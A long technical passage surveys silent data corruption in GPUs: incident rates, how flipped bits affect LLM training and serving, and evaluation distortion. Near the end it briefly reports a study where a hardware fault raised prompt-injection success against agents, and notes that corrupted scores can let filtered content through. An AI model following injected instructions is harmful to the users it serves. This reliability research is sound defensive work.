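The number of GPU-hours per incident makes runs of different sizes comparable. For Llama 3, 16,000 GPUs × 54 days × 24 hours gives 20.7 million GPU-hours, and dividing by six gives about 3.5 million per incident. For AEGIS, 35 million divided by 18 gives about 1.9 million. The expected interval on a larger cluster is then

hours between incidents = GPU-hours per incident ÷ number of GPUs

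| Run | Events | GPU-hours per event | Interval on 100,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3, interruptions | 6 | 3.5 million | 35 hours |
| ByteDance, all detected incidents | 18 | 1.9 million | 19 hours |
| ByteDance, visible failures only | 3 | 11.7 million | 117 hours |
| Meta's 32,000-GPU job, numerical interruptions | 37 | about 1.5 million (estimate) | about 15 hours |

A 30-day run on 100,000 GPUs would have about 21 incidents at the Llama 3 rate and 37 at the ByteDance rate. A single server with eight GPUs would average one incident every 49 years at the first rate and every 28 years at the second. That average doesn't describe any actual server well, because most would never have an incident and the few with a defective GPU might have many.

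The difference between the Llama 3 and ByteDance rates could be due to chance. If incidents are independent and occur at a constant rate, the six Llama 3 incidents are consistent with a long-run average of about two to 13 (95% confidence interval), or one incident per 1.6 to 9.4 million GPU-hours. The ByteDance range of 1.2 to 3.3 million GPU-hours overlaps with this one. The true uncertainty is larger, because incidents on the same faulty GPU are not independent.

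### Why the figures are not like for like

The Llama 3 figure counts only interruptions, while the AEGIS figure also includes errors that did not interrupt anything. ByteDance's three visible failures are the closest match to Llama 3's interruptions, and by that comparison Llama 3's rate was more than three times as high. If only one in six of Llama 3's incidents had been visible, as at ByteDance, its six interruptions would imply 36 incidents, or one every six hours on 100,000 GPUs. This is a guess, because it applies ByteDance's ratio to a different fleet, and some of Meta's six may have been found by checks rather than through visible failures. But it shows how much the measured rate depends on which errors a company looks for.

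Incident rates also depend on how quickly a company finds and removes faulty machines, since one that takes longer will record more incidents from the same number of bad chips. ByteDance had 1.4 incidents per faulty GPU, and Meta's 32,000-GPU job had 5.3 interruptions per faulty server. Counting faulty hardware instead of incidents lowers Meta's estimated rate from one per 1.5 million GPU-hours to one per eight million, but ByteDance's only from one per 1.9 million to one per 2.7 million.

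CPU defect rates also depend on whether a study counts processors or cores. A processor with 24 defective cores counts once in Alibaba's total but would count 24 times in a tally of mercurial cores. About half of Alibaba's faulty processors had a single defective core, and in the rest every core was affected. Google has reported that processors with several bad cores are uncommon. Wang and colleagues suspect that Alibaba found more of them because its tests were better at detecting faults in how cores share data.

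Screening hardware before use lowers the rate of silent data corruption during training. ByteDance's 18 incidents all came from GPUs that had passed its stress tests. At Alibaba, tests before service caught nine faulty processors for every one found later. The published figures do not show how thoroughly Meta screened the GPUs for Llama 3, so an operator who skips screening cannot assume that ByteDance's or Meta's rate applies.

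These rates also come from only a few companies. *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026), Google's most recent account of its training chips, covers five generations but gives no rate of silent corruption. It reports *goodput*, the share of running time a system spends on useful training progress, which was 97% for Gemini 1.0 and 93% for the larger Gemini 2.5 runs. Goodput can't be used as a corruption rate, because it combines all causes of lost time and counts a corrupted step that nobody notices as useful progress.

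Jouppi and colleagues provide evidence that earlier counts were too low. Ironwood, the TPU that Google introduced in 2025, has a circuit that repeats a random sample of calculations and compares the results. Across Google's fleet, the circuit has consistently found defective chips that every other screening method missed, though Google has not said how many.

This report has no comparable counts for OpenAI, Anthropic or xAI. The missing counts could bias the record in either direction, since a company with few incidents may see nothing worth publishing and one with many may prefer not to disclose them. Wang and colleagues suggest that Google and Meta withheld exact numbers for their CPU fleets for business reasons.

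## What a corrupted number does to a training run

A wrong number in a training step can crash the program, turn the loss into NaN, raise the loss for a while, or change the weights without any visible sign. The outcome depends mainly on how large the error is and where in the step it occurs. Whether the model recovers depends on how often the faulty chip repeats the error.

### How far one flipped bit moves a number

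Bfloat16 stores 0.5 as sign 0, exponent 01111110 and fraction 0000000. Flipping a single bit has these effects:

| Flipped bit | 0.5 becomes |
|---|---|
| Lowest fraction bit | 0.5039 |
| Highest fraction bit | 0.75 |
| Sign bit | −0.5 |
| Lowest exponent bit | 1.0 |
| Second-highest exponent bit | 2.7 × 10⁻²⁰ |
| Highest exponent bit | 1.7 × 10³⁸ |

*TrainSDC* (Xia, Xu and colleagues, 2026) gives the general rule for flips in the exponent. If the exponent bits are numbered from 0 (lowest) to 7 (highest), turning bit j from 0 to 1 multiplies the number by 2 to the power 2ʲ, and turning it from 1 to 0 divides the number by the same factor. The factor is 2 for the lowest bit, 65,536 for bit 4 and about 3.4 × 10³⁸ for the highest. A flip in the fraction changes a number by at most half its value.

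Any number smaller than 2 has a 0 in its top exponent bit, so a flip there always makes it larger. Gradients are usually far smaller than 2, and several of their other exponent bits may also be 0. A gradient of 2⁻²⁰, about one millionth, has exponent bits 01101011. Flipping the fourth of these bits turns it into 0.0625.

Altenbernd, Wiesner and Kao (2026), in *Exploring Silent Data Corruption as a Reliability Challenge in LLM Training*, tested which bits matter during training. They trained a language model with 60 million weights for 1,000 steps on one GPU. In about one step in ten, they flipped a bit in an input to a matrix-multiplication instruction and restored it afterwards, so that only the calculation was wrong. Flipping the sign bit, any fraction bit or any of the three lowest exponent bits, which change a number by at most a factor of 16, made no noticeable difference. Flipping either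 of the next two exponent bits raised the loss, and flipping any of the top three produced NaN.

### From one chip to every copy of the model

In the forward pass, the model's structure limits the damage from a wrong number. Suppose a chip returns 1,000,000 for one entry in a list of 4,096 numbers that should all be about 1. Many models next apply a normalization layer, which divides the list by its root mean square, here 15,625. The wrong entry becomes 64, and the others shrink to about 0.00006. The layer has lost most of what it had computed for that token, but the error can't grow without limit, and the loss averages the bad prediction with thousands of good ones. The program also discards the wrong number after using it. *LLM-PRISM* contrasts errors in these intermediate values with errors in weight gradients, which feed directly into updates to the model's weights.

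The backward pass has no such limit. It is linear in the gradient signal, so if one part of the signal is 1,000 times too large, its contribution to every earlier layer's gradient is also 1,000 times too large. In most of Altenbernd and colleagues' runs, the *gradient norm* (the square root of the sum of all squared gradients) stayed near 2. Faults in the backward pass raised it to between 100 and 10¹⁹, and in a few cases to infinity, while faults in the forward pass never produced such a jump.

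The all-reduce then spreads the error to every copy. If one of N copies has an error e in a gradient, the average is wrong by e/N. With 1,000 copies, a small error almost disappears, but an error of 10¹⁹ is only reduced to 10¹⁶. Every copy applies the same wrong average, so the copies still match afterwards.

Most training programs *clip* gradients. If the norm of the gradients exceeds a limit, often 1, the program multiplies every gradient by the limit divided by the norm. Suppose the limit is 1, the correct gradients have a norm of 2, and one corrupted entry is 1,000,000. Clipping multiplies everything by about one millionth, which reduces the corrupted entry to about 1 and the norm of the correct gradients to about 0.000002. This limits the damage, but the resulting step consists almost entirely of the error.

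An infinite norm instead makes the scaling factor 1/∞ = 0, so the program sets every gradient to zero and the work of all the machines in that step is lost. The norm can be infinite even if every gradient is finite, because the calculation squares each gradient, and the square of 10²⁰ is too large for float32.

The optimizer, the part of the program that changes the weights, can prolong the effect. Adam, a widely used optimizer, keeps two running averages for each weight w. Leaving out minor corrections, its rule with common settings is:

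- m ← 0.9·m + 0.1·g
- v ← 0.999·v + 0.001·g²
- w ← w − η·m/√v

Adam keeps a running average m of each weight's gradient and a running average v of the squared gradient, and it moves the weight by the learning rate η times m/√v. With the default settings, a corrupted gradient g that is far larger than usual makes m about 0.1·g and √v about 0.032·g, so the weight moves by about 3.2η however large g is. Because m shrinks by only a tenth per step, the weight keeps moving in the wrong direction, by about 32η in total. The average v falls by only 0.1% per step. After an error 1,000 times the usual gradient, v takes about 7,000 steps to return to normal, and at first the weight learns about 30 times more slowly than it should.

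When Altenbernd and colleagues switched off gradient clipping, one corrupted gradient drove v to infinity. Dividing by infinity gives zero, so the affected weights stopped changing and training stalled. With clipping on, training continued, but the loss still rose after faults in the backward pass.

### Crashes and NaN

Some errors stop the program. Zheng and colleagues describe a mixture-of-experts model at ByteDance that counts how many tokens to send to each sub-network and reserves memory accordingly. A defective GPU incorrectly filled in the table that assigns tokens to sub-networks, so the table no longer matched the reserved memory and the program stopped with an error about array sizes. In another case, a GPU miscalculated a remainder that should have kept token numbers within the vocabulary, and the program crashed when it looked up a token that did not exist. In both cases the line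 of code that failed was correct, but the error message suggested a software bug. A crash is still the least harmful outcome for the model, because engineers can resume from a checkpoint saved before the error.

A NaN can spread through the whole model in one step. Any sum that includes a NaN is NaN, so one bad gradient makes the averaged gradient NaN in every copy of the model. The gradient norm then becomes NaN, and clipping uses that norm to scale every gradient, so they all become NaN. Meta reports that NaNs spread this way from one accelerator to the entire cluster and can halt it. Restarting from a checkpoint helps only until the faulty machine produces another NaN.

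Skipping the steps that contain NaN may not save a training run. On a machine with a known defect, Amazon researchers trained a model that represents each token with 6,144 numbers. Very large gradients appeared and the loss drifted upwards before the first NaN. When they skipped every step with a NaN, training still broke down after about 1,500 steps, probably because large finite errors were reaching the weights.

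### Spikes that come and go

ByteDance engineers once started ten training runs from the same checkpoint on the same cluster. The loss jumped sharply in runs 1 and 2, while runs 3 and 4 were normal. It jumped again in runs 5, 6, 8 and 9, at different steps from before. A bug in the code would usually appear at the same point each time, so the engineers suspected hardware. They stopped training, took the affected machines offline and confirmed a defective GPU.

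The engineers found a defective GPU, which is stronger evidence of a hardware fault than the changing steps. Repeated runs differ slightly unless the training program fixes the order of its additions, so an unstable model could spike at different steps even without a hardware fault.

Altenbernd and colleagues could measure how spikes fade because they controlled the fault. A fault in a single step left the loss after 1,000 steps at 4.30, the same as without faults. A fault lasting nine consecutive steps left it at 4.35, and the spike was higher and took longer to fade. They also varied how often a fault occurred:

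| Steps with a fault | Loss after 1,000 steps |
|---|---|
| None | 4.30 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 4.30 |
| 1 in 100 | 4.33 |
| 1 in 10 | 4.77 |
| Every step | 7.38 |

Training can lose progress even when a spike in the loss fades. In longer runs of 10,000 steps, the researchers injected a fault about every 100 steps, each lasting one to five steps. The loss of the 60-million-weight model ended at 3.61 instead of 3.50, and models with 350 million and 1.3 billion weights also finished worse. The faulty runs finished 3,000 to 4,000 steps behind the fault-free runs, or 30 to 40 steps per fault. Repeating the affected steps without the fault brought the loss back to normal, which confirms that the faults caused the damage.

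The researchers deliberately used fault rates far above those in production. If each fault set a large cluster back by a similar number of steps, the known interruptions to Llama 3's training, about one every nine days, would have delayed it little. This estimate assumes that a fault stops after a few steps, but a defective GPU that stays in the cluster can produce errors for weeks.

### Drift with no visible sign

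Ma, Pei and colleagues at Amazon studied real defects instead of simulated ones in *Understanding Silent Data Corruption in LLM Training* (2025). They took 15 machines that had failed a cloud provider's tests because of silent corruption and paired each with a healthy machine. Both machines in a pair ran the same training program at the same time, with the order of calculations fixed. The healthy machines agreed exactly with one another, so any difference within a pair came from the hardware.

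The researchers measured the errors in three ways. They first checked the output of each attention and feed-forward layer against the correct values, and replaced any wrong ones before the next layer so that errors could not build up. Twelve of the 15 machines made errors in this test. On the worst machine, 2.9% of the numbers from attention layers in the forward pass were wrong. Another made errors only in the backward pass, at a rate of less than one in 100 trillion. The errors came in bursts, separated by long periods with none.

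Checking the machines affected how often they made errors. One machine rarely made errors when the researchers compared every layer, but its gradients were wrong at every step when they compared only once per step. They attribute the difference to the extra communication that comparing every layer required, which left the accelerators less busy. A test that slows a machine down may therefore underestimate its error rate.

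In the second experiment, the researchers copied the healthy machine's weights to the faulty one after every step and compared the gradients. The norm of the difference was at most 5.1% of the norm of the correct gradient. Some individual numbers in the first experiment were wrong by very large factors, so many of those errors were probably in numbers too small to matter to the whole gradient.

In the third experiment, the researchers trained a model of about eight billion weights for 2,500 steps and let errors accumulate. The loss curves on the defective machines looked identical to those on the healthy one, but the weights moved steadily apart. On one machine, the weights matched exactly until the first error at step 450, then quickly diverged.

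The weights drifted at similar speeds on most machines, although some machines made errors far more often than others. The researchers conclude that an error pushes training onto a different path and that training then amplifies the difference. A harmless change, such as adding numbers in a different order, can also cause this kind of divergence. Training has many roughly equally good solutions, and a model that reaches a different one may work just as well, so the drift alone does not show that the models had become worse.

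The researchers tested this by fine-tuning Mistral 7B, a model with seven billion weights, on six sets of multiple-choice questions (fine-tuning is further training for a particular task). The main part of the paper gives full results for three of the sets. On CosmosQA, a reading-comprehension test, the model trained on the healthy machine was 90.79% accurate. Changing only the order of the training examples changed 6.7% of the answers. On all but one defective machine, hardware errors changed no more answers than that, and accuracy stayed about the same.

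The exception, a model fine-tuned on CosmosQA, scored 0%. Random guessing among four options would score about 25%, so the model had probably stopped giving usable answers. Its loss had jumped near the end of fine-tuning, leaving no time to recover. Loss spiked similarly on two other machines, but earlier in training, and it recovered. The machine that produced the failed model also produced normal models for the mathematics and science tasks, so a normal result on one task does not show that a machine will train correctly on another.

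### Errors in attention and in gradients

Unlike Ma and colleagues, who could not choose where their machines failed, Xia and colleagues injected faults so that they could compare different parts of a model. They used two small language models, with 124 million and 135 million weights. In 1% of training steps, they picked 100,000 numbers produced by one part of the model and flipped four random bits in each. They recorded the largest difference in loss from a fault-free run and the difference that remained at the end, about 800 to 950 steps after training resumed from a checkpoint.

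Of the errors in the forward pass, those in the queries and keys of attention did the most lasting damage. Attention computes a query, a key and a value for each token. It compares a token's query with the keys of other tokens, turns the scores into weights that add up to 1, and returns the weighted average of the values. A corrupted query or key makes the model attend to the wrong tokens, but the result still looks normal because it is an average of correct values, whereas a corrupted value enters the average at its wrong size.

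Faults in values and feed-forward layers caused the biggest immediate jumps in the loss, which faded as training continued. Faults in queries and keys barely moved the loss at first but left the largest differences in the loss at the end of training. The pattern held in the larger of the two models when the researchers made faults ten times rarer, moved them to another layer or changed how many numbers they corrupted.

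Altenbernd and colleagues found that forward-pass faults had almost no effect on the final loss. This is compatible with Xia and colleagues' finding because Xia's group could detect much smaller changes. The final losses of its repeated fault-free runs differed by less than 0.0005, whereas those of Altenbernd's group varied by about 0.006 between random starting points. A lasting difference of 0.002 would therefore be noticeable in Xia's experiment but not in Altenbernd's. Xia's group also corrupted many more numbers at once.

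In the backward pass, it made much less difference which part of the model had the fault. The harm depended mainly on the size of the gradients, because small gradients have more exponent bits that a flip can turn from 0 to 1. Xia and colleagues tested this by multiplying the loss by 2¹⁵ before the backward pass and dividing the gradients by the same factor before updating the weights. Apart from rounding, this leaves the update unchanged. But the gradient of 2⁻²⁰ from the earlier example becomes 2⁻⁵ during the backward pass, so bit 4 of its exponent is now 1, and flipping it makes the number smaller, which does much less harm.

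In one test, ten numbers at a time were corrupted in almost every training step of a model with the design of Llama 3.2-1B, which has about a billion weights. Without protection, the final loss was 0.0172 higher than in a fault-free run. Scaling the gradients reduced the difference to 0.0003, while checking only the queries and keys reduced it to 0.0169. Gradient errors therefore caused nearly all the lasting damage in this test, even though queries and keys were the weakest point of the forward pass. When 100,000 numbers were corrupted at a time, scaling alone no longer prevented failure.

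Both injection studies, like the single-flip experiments described earlier, probably overstate how often errors are large. Four random flips in a 16-bit number will hit at least one exponent bit more than 90% of the time, and the Berlin researchers deliberately chose mostly exponent bits. The studies are better evidence of where a large error does harm than of how often a defective GPU produces one.

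### Does training heal itself?

Training tolerates a lot of noise. Each step uses a random sample of the data, so its gradient is only an estimate, and later steps can correct earlier errors. Zheng and colleagues tested how well training also tolerates corrupted numbers by changing 10% of the values in the calculation by 1% or 10%. The loss at first differed by less than 5% from that of an unmodified run, and the difference became harder to see as training continued.

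The test covers only mild errors. A change of 10% or less resembles a flip in one of the lower fraction bits, which was also harmless in the Berlin experiments. The test doesn't cover a gradient that is wrong by a factor of 65,536, or zeros in place of correct values, which made up half the corrupted numbers in the gate-level simulation by NVIDIA and Duke University.

Errors from a defective GPU also differ from ordinary noise because they can repeat. If each step adds a small random error to a weight, the errors mostly cancel, and after 10,000 steps their total is about 100 times the size of one error. If every error points the same way, the total is 10,000 times the size of one error. Gradient updates will counteract this drift, but training will settle in the wrong place. With a constant error b in the gradient, the simple update rule becomes w ← w − η·(g + b), so the weight stops moving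 when the true gradient g equals −b instead of zero.

*LLM-PRISM* criticizes earlier research for mostly studying one-time bit flips rather than lasting faults. For the paper, researchers at NVIDIA and the University of Rochester simulated lasting faults in the circuits of an H100 GPU and collected over 6,000 error patterns. One fault in a matrix unit damaged the same bit in small square patches of the output, while another in a memory cache corrupted an entire row. The researchers then injected such patterns into 7,664 training runs. The models withstood rare faults, but some combinations of fault location and number format made training fail even at moderate fault rates.

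The training settings matter too. Amazon researchers trained a model on 12 defective machines with different values of the learning rate, which is η in the update rule, and of the factor by which Adam shrinks v at each step (0.999 in the example above). They counted a machine as significantly worse if its final loss was more than 0.5% above the healthy machine's:

| Learning rate | Factor for v | Healthy machine's loss | Worst defective machine | Significantly worse |
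|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0005 | 0.95 | 2.6745 | 0.17% higher | 0 |
| 0.001 | 0.95 | 2.6350 | 0.32% higher | 0 |
| 0.005 | 0.95 | 2.6133 | Training failed | 5 |
| 0.0005 | 0.999 | 2.7578 | 3.08% higher | 6 |

The highest learning rate gave the best model on healthy hardware and caused a complete failure on one defective machine. Developers who tune a run for the lowest loss may therefore make it more sensitive to hardware faults. But when the researchers trained for the first 2,000 steps on a healthy machine before moving to the defective ones, the highest learning rate did almost no harm, and the worst final loss was 0.05% above the healthy machine's.

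Capping each gradient separately helped only partly. The best cap prevented the failure at the highest learning rate and left the worst machine 0.83% behind, but it also slightly raised the loss on the healthy machine. No cap stopped the NaNs in the larger model.

Meta says that training recovers from only "a limited subset" of silent corruptions and that this is not enough in most realistic situations. It bases this on its experience operating clusters but published no measurements. Amazon's experiments on real defective machines give a more favourable picture for stable settings, since most models ended with normal losses, but they also confirm that recovery can fail, particularly when training is unstable or when the error comes too late for later steps to correct it. The published evidence supports Meta's warning that developers shouldn't rely on recovery, but not its claim about most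 realistic situations.

### Damage to a finished model

None of these studies showed that silent corruption made a finished large model worse. A direct test would require training the same model twice, once on healthy hardware and once with a known fault. The largest model that Ma and colleagues trained from scratch had about eight billion weights, and they ran 2,500 of its 100,000 scheduled steps. Xia and colleagues used about 100 million tokens of text in each main run, a tiny fraction of the text used to train a commercial model.

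Small tests could overstate or understate the effect of corruption on a large training run. Ma and colleagues ran the whole model on the faulty machine, whereas healthy machines in a large cluster would dilute small errors. But a large run lasts much longer, has more machines that could fail, and may use less stable settings. Ma and colleagues saw no spikes when they trained models from scratch and suggest that their runs may have been too short or their models too small.

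The production evidence from ByteDance is stronger because it comes from real training jobs, and it shows that silent errors can spoil checkpoints. Zheng and colleagues recorded every intermediate result on defective GPUs and found that wrong values appeared well before the loss changed. When the loss spikes, engineers can't tell from it which earlier checkpoints are sound. They estimate that a fault visible in the loss once in 10,000 steps could contaminate ten or more checkpoints. Retraining would take about 1.5% of the full run's compute, a figure they call optimistic.

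These cases do not show what would have happened if training had continued. Engineers stopped the affected runs, and ByteDance's AEGIS system intercepted 15 incidents that caused no visible failure. Meta warns that corrupted gradients can create an illusion of progress for weeks or months, but gives no measured example. Ordinary testing would catch a model that scores 0%, but a loss 1% higher than it should be would be much harder to notice, because the developers would have no clean version of the model for comparison.

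## What a corrupted number does to a model that is answering users

A model's weights stay fixed while it answers users, so errors cannot build up in them as they can during training. The number of answers an error damages depends on where the wrong number is and how long it stays there. A server loads the weights into GPU memory when it starts, then reads the same copy for every token of every request.

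| What goes wrong | Answers at risk | What ends the problem |
|---|---|---|
| One miscalculation, for example after a particle strike | Usually one | The end of that answer |
| A changed bit in a stored weight | Every answer that uses the weight | Reloading the weights |
| A lasting defect in the chip | Any answer whose numbers trigger the defect | Removing the GPU |

A single wrong number can affect the rest of an answer if it enters the *key-value cache*, where a model saves the attention keys and values of earlier tokens and reads them back for each new token. Altenbernd, Everingham and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting Cauchy-Schwarz Norm Bounds for SDC Detection in LLM Inference*, flipped bits in four models with about seven or eight billion weights each. Most of these faults left the generated text unchanged. Even fewer changed it when the models ran without the cache and recomputed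 the keys and values at every step. Some servers share cached entries between requests that begin with the same instructions, so one wrong entry could affect several users.

Defective chips and particle strikes flip bits by accident, but attackers can also flip them deliberately, as Hong and colleagues showed in *Terminal Brain Damage* (2019).

### How often a flipped bit changes the answer

Chai, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Analysis of LLM Vulnerability to GPU Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the numbers that individual GPU instructions were about to use. They tested six small language models, with 124 million to 3.2 billion weights, on an NVIDIA A100 GPU. Each model ran 4,000 times, with between one and eight flips per run. The researchers counted a run as unchanged if every token matched a fault-free run, as silently altered if any token differed, and as crashed if the program stopped.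 The averages over all six models were:

| Flipped bits per run | Unchanged | Altered or crashed |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 78.3% | 21.7% |
| 8 | 14.4% | 85.6% |

The flips acted almost independently. If each one had a 21.7% chance of changing the output, eight independent flips would leave it unchanged in 0.783⁸, or 14.1%, of runs, which is very close to the measured share.

Crashes increased much faster than silent changes as the researchers flipped more bits, probably because a program that crashes can't return a wrong answer. Most crashes came from bad memory addresses. GPUs calculate addresses with integer instructions, and a wrong address often points to memory that the program isn't allowed to access. The researchers traced 89% of 200 silently altered outputs to wrong numerical values and 11% to wrong addresses. In one case, a single flip turned 0.2 into 6.8 × 10³⁷. In another, the GPU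 computed the right value but wrote it to the wrong place.

Flips in the top exponent bit of a 32-bit number were by far the most likely to alter an answer silently, doing so in up to 23.4% of runs with GPT-2 and 24.2% with Llama 3.2. Flips in the lowest bits did so in less than 1% of runs. Crashes depended much less on which bit flipped, since changing any bit of an address makes the address wrong.

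These percentages are the chance of a bad outcome once a fault has occurred, so they don't measure how often users receive corrupted answers. The experiments also used small models and only one example or passage from each test set.

### Which layers, bits and moments matter

Huang, Di and Li (2026), in *Not All Errors Are Equal*, measured the effect on test scores. They used three models with 3.8 to 8.5 billion weights and 13 tasks, including multiple-choice questions, mathematics and programming. In each trial they flipped one bit, either in the result of a calculation or in a stored weight. They repeated each setting ten times per question and always used greedy decoding. The table gives average accuracy over the three models for yes-or-no questions (BoolQ), school mathematics (GSM8K) and programming (HumanEval):

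| Fault | BoolQ | GSM8K | HumanEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 83.71% | 61.22% | 42.43% |
| Miscalculation at the first token of the answer | 79.47% | 59.97% | 38.48% |
| Flipped weight at the first token | 83.12% | 59.02% | 37.43% |
| Miscalculation at a later token | 83.71% | 60.47% | 41.99% |
| Flipped weight at a later token | 83.71% | 60.23% | 41.85% |

On BoolQ, the first token is the answer, so later faults have no effect. On GSM8K and HumanEval, which need longer answers, a flipped weight did more damage than a miscalculation because the weight stayed wrong for every remaining token. The largest average drops were about four percentage points on multiple-choice tasks and five on tasks with longer answers.

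Accuracy scores can miss damage to a model's output, since a faulty answer may still contain the right letter or number. *Demystifying the Resilience of Large Language Models* (Sun, Coalson and colleagues, 2025) found that these scores can suggest resilience even when the generated text is clearly worse, and that tasks requiring more complex reasoning suffered more. In Chai's experiments, by contrast, one mathematics problem was among the tasks least affected by faults, though that result may not hold for other problems.

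Faults in the last three or four layers did the most damage in Huang's tests. On ARC, a set of school science questions, the smallest model scored 85.2% without faults, between 81.3% and 82.2% when faults hit any of the first 29 layers, and about 80.2% to 80.4% when they hit the last three. Later layers can dilute an earlier error, but an error near the end has few layers left to pass through. Chai's team similarly found that the output layer, which gives each token its score, was the most vulnerable component in all six models, but in the largest Llama model it tested, the first layer was also very vulnerable, with an error rate close to 30%.

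Huang's team found that errors in the last layer did the most damage in the step that shrinks the feed-forward network's long list of numbers back to its usual length. A fault there cut BoolQ accuracy by seven to ten percentage points, depending on the model. The researchers suggest that shrinking the list concentrates the error. Another possible reason is that the result of this step is added directly to the running total that the model passes to its output, with no further matrix multiplication in the layer to dilute the error.

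The damage from a bit flip also depends on the bit's position and the number format. In one float16 test, flipping the top exponent bit reduced BoolQ accuracy to 62.8%, while flipping any other bit left it above 80%. Bfloat16 was the most vulnerable of the formats tested, because its longer exponent makes the same flip far more damaging. Integer formats withstood flips best.

For one mathematics problem, the researchers injected 100 faults at every fourth token from the 4th to the 64th. The final answer was nearly always right, except that faults at two of these tokens lowered accuracy by up to 10%. The researchers suggest that such tokens carry numbers that the rest of the solution depends on.

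ECC memory should correct a single flipped bit, so two flips in the same weight are a more realistic memory fault. For one model, two flips lowered average accuracy on the 13 tasks to 61.9%, compared with 64.0% for a single flip.

### Fluent mistakes and garbled text

A few flipped bits tend to leave a model's grammar intact. Wen, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding LLM Hallucinations Caused by Soft Errors*, flipped random bits in the weights of models with one to eight billion parameters, at rates from one bit in a trillion to one in 10,000. They then tested the models on competition mathematics or programming problems. At low rates, most of the corrupted answers were grammatical but contained faulty reasoning. As the rate rose on the mathematics problems, models began to mix languages or stop early, and then to produce strings of meaningless tokens. On programming problems the change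 was abrupt, and above one flip per billion bits all the corrupted answers were garbled.

A model with seven billion 16-bit weights has 112 billion bits, so a rate of one flip per billion bits means about 112 flips. At one per trillion, roughly nine out of ten copies of the model would have no flipped bits. Some of the faulty reasoning recorded at the lowest flip rates was therefore probably mistakes the models would have made without any flips.

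*How Do Hardware Faults Manifest Differently in LLM Agents?* (Rubey, Coalson and colleagues, 2026) gives stronger evidence for fluent errors. An *agent* is a language model that acts through software tools, reads the results and decides what to do next. The researchers flipped two bits in one randomly chosen weight and left the error in place for the whole task. They compared more than 4,300 such runs with over 2,400 fault-free runs, using models with about 30 billion weights.

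Some faults were obvious. In a test where the model controlled smart-home devices, accuracy fell from 75.6% to 71.4%, and the average output became 51% longer, mostly because in some runs the model repeated one token until it reached a length limit. In a test with several rounds of actions, agents never recovered from such repetition, but they recovered from up to 26% of incorrectly formatted tool calls, for example by detecting that nothing had changed and trying again. In other runs, the model wrote fluently and took a valid but wrong action, for example by misreading a number or reporting a problem to the wrong person.

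A fluent mistake is weak evidence of a hardware fault because healthy machines also produce them. Suppose a healthy machine answers 20% of questions wrongly and a faulty one 25%. The faulty machine is only 1.25 times as likely to give a wrong answer. Gibberish is stronger evidence. If the healthy machine produces it once in a million answers and the faulty one once in a thousand, the faulty machine is 1,000 times as likely to produce it. Asking the same question again may not reveal whether the hardware was at fault, because the second request may go to another machine and random sampling can change the answer.

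Garbled text is easier to notice, but it doesn't prove that a chip is faulty. In February 2024 ChatGPT produced nonsensical text, and OpenAI (2024) traced the problem to kernels that gave incorrect results on certain GPU configurations. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* describes a less obvious case. Users began reporting worse answers from its Claude models in early August 2025, but Anthropic found the first reports hard to distinguish from normal variation in user feedback and opened an investigation only in late August. The investigation found three infrastructure bugs. Both companies' problems were in software, but a defective GPU could produce the same symptoms.

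### Tracing a fault in a serving cluster

According to Meta, silent corruption in inference can affect thousands of users. To find the source, engineers have to record intermediate results at each stage of the calculation, which takes substantial resources. They cannot safely use the cluster until they identify the faulty machine, because it could corrupt more answers. Automated detectors find large deviations fairly easily, but small ones require extensive debugging. Meta says this work involves hundreds of engineers and interrupts services, but it doesn't report how many incidents occur or how long a fault typically takes to find.

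Standard tests may not find the faulty machine either. Zheng and colleagues report that the small synthetic test programs common in the industry miss more than 60% of defective GPUs, so a server with a defective GPU can pass its checks and go back to answering users.

### Privacy and integrity rules

Meta also warns that corrupted outputs can bypass rules that protect privacy or the integrity of a service. It gives no example, but many such rules depend on a calculated score. Suppose a program blocks any post that a model scores above 0.9. Flipping one exponent bit can turn a score of 0.96 into 0.24, and the program would then let the post through.

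Rubey's team measured a related risk, *prompt injection*, in which an attacker hides instructions in material that an agent reads. On average, hardware faults changed the success rate of these attacks by less than two percentage points. But when the researchers repeated the whole test with one fault that had led to a successful attack, the success rate rose from 31% to 43%. In the part that simulates the messaging service Slack, it rose from 57% to 92%. The agent still completed 58% of its ordinary tasks, compared with 56% without the fault, so a check of its usefulness would have missed the fault. The researchers chose this fault because it had caused a failure, so the result shows that such faults exist but not how common they are.

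### Test scores from a faulty machine

A faulty machine could also distort a model's test results without anyone noticing. This is an inference from the fault experiments, not a documented case. Suppose a developer divides 1,000 questions equally among eight GPUs, and one GPU has a fault that lowers accuracy from 80% to 75%, a drop similar to the largest average loss in Huang's experiments. That GPU would answer 125 questions and get about six more wrong than a working GPU would. The overall score would fall from 80% to about 79.4%, with no missing answers or error messages to reveal the fault.

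With 1,000 questions, the choice of questions alone gives the score a standard error of about 1.3 percentage points, so a drop of 0.6 points would not look unusual, but it could still reverse the ranking of two models with similar scores. Repeating the test might not reveal the fault, because scores can also vary between runs on healthy machines. Comparing the GPUs' separate scores would not reliably reveal it either, since a score based on 125 questions has a standard error of about 3.6 points, most of the five-point difference.

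## Why the same input gives different outputs on healthy chips

Healthy chips can also give different answers to the same question, even under greedy decoding. In September 2025 Thinking Machines argued that ordinary language-model inference varies mainly because the server is handling a different number of requests each time. The usual explanation is that a GPU's thousands of parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order, which changes the order of the additions and therefore the rounding. The software developer Simon Willison (2025) wrote that he, like many others, had accepted this explanation. Thinking Machines argued that it applies to only a few operations.

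### Where random thread order matters

The usual explanation holds for *atomic adds*, in which many cores add to a shared total in whatever order they finish. *Scatter-add*, which adds each number in a list to the total at the position given by a second list, can work this way. Several numbers may go to the same position, so the order of additions can affect the result. Zheng and colleagues found that scatter-add results on a GPU varied around their average by up to a few thousandths. With a fixed order of additions, the results matched in every bit.

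Most operations in a language model don't need atomic adds. Usually each core can add up whole rows by itself, and when several cores must share a row, the kernel can combine their partial sums in a fixed order. Thinking Machines names only one common language-model operation that loses much speed without atomic adds, the backward pass of FlashAttention, which inference doesn't run.

Thinking Machines also tested the usual explanation by multiplying the same two 2,048-by-2,048 bfloat16 matrices on a GPU 1,000 times. Every result was bitwise identical, although the GPU was running many threads at once.

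This test does not cover every kernel. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (Zhang, Ding and colleagues, 2025) states that when a matrix multiplication splits each sum between cores, thread scheduling can affect the order in which the partial sums are combined. The test's 2,048 by 2,048 matrices were probably large enough that the kernel did not need to split the sums.

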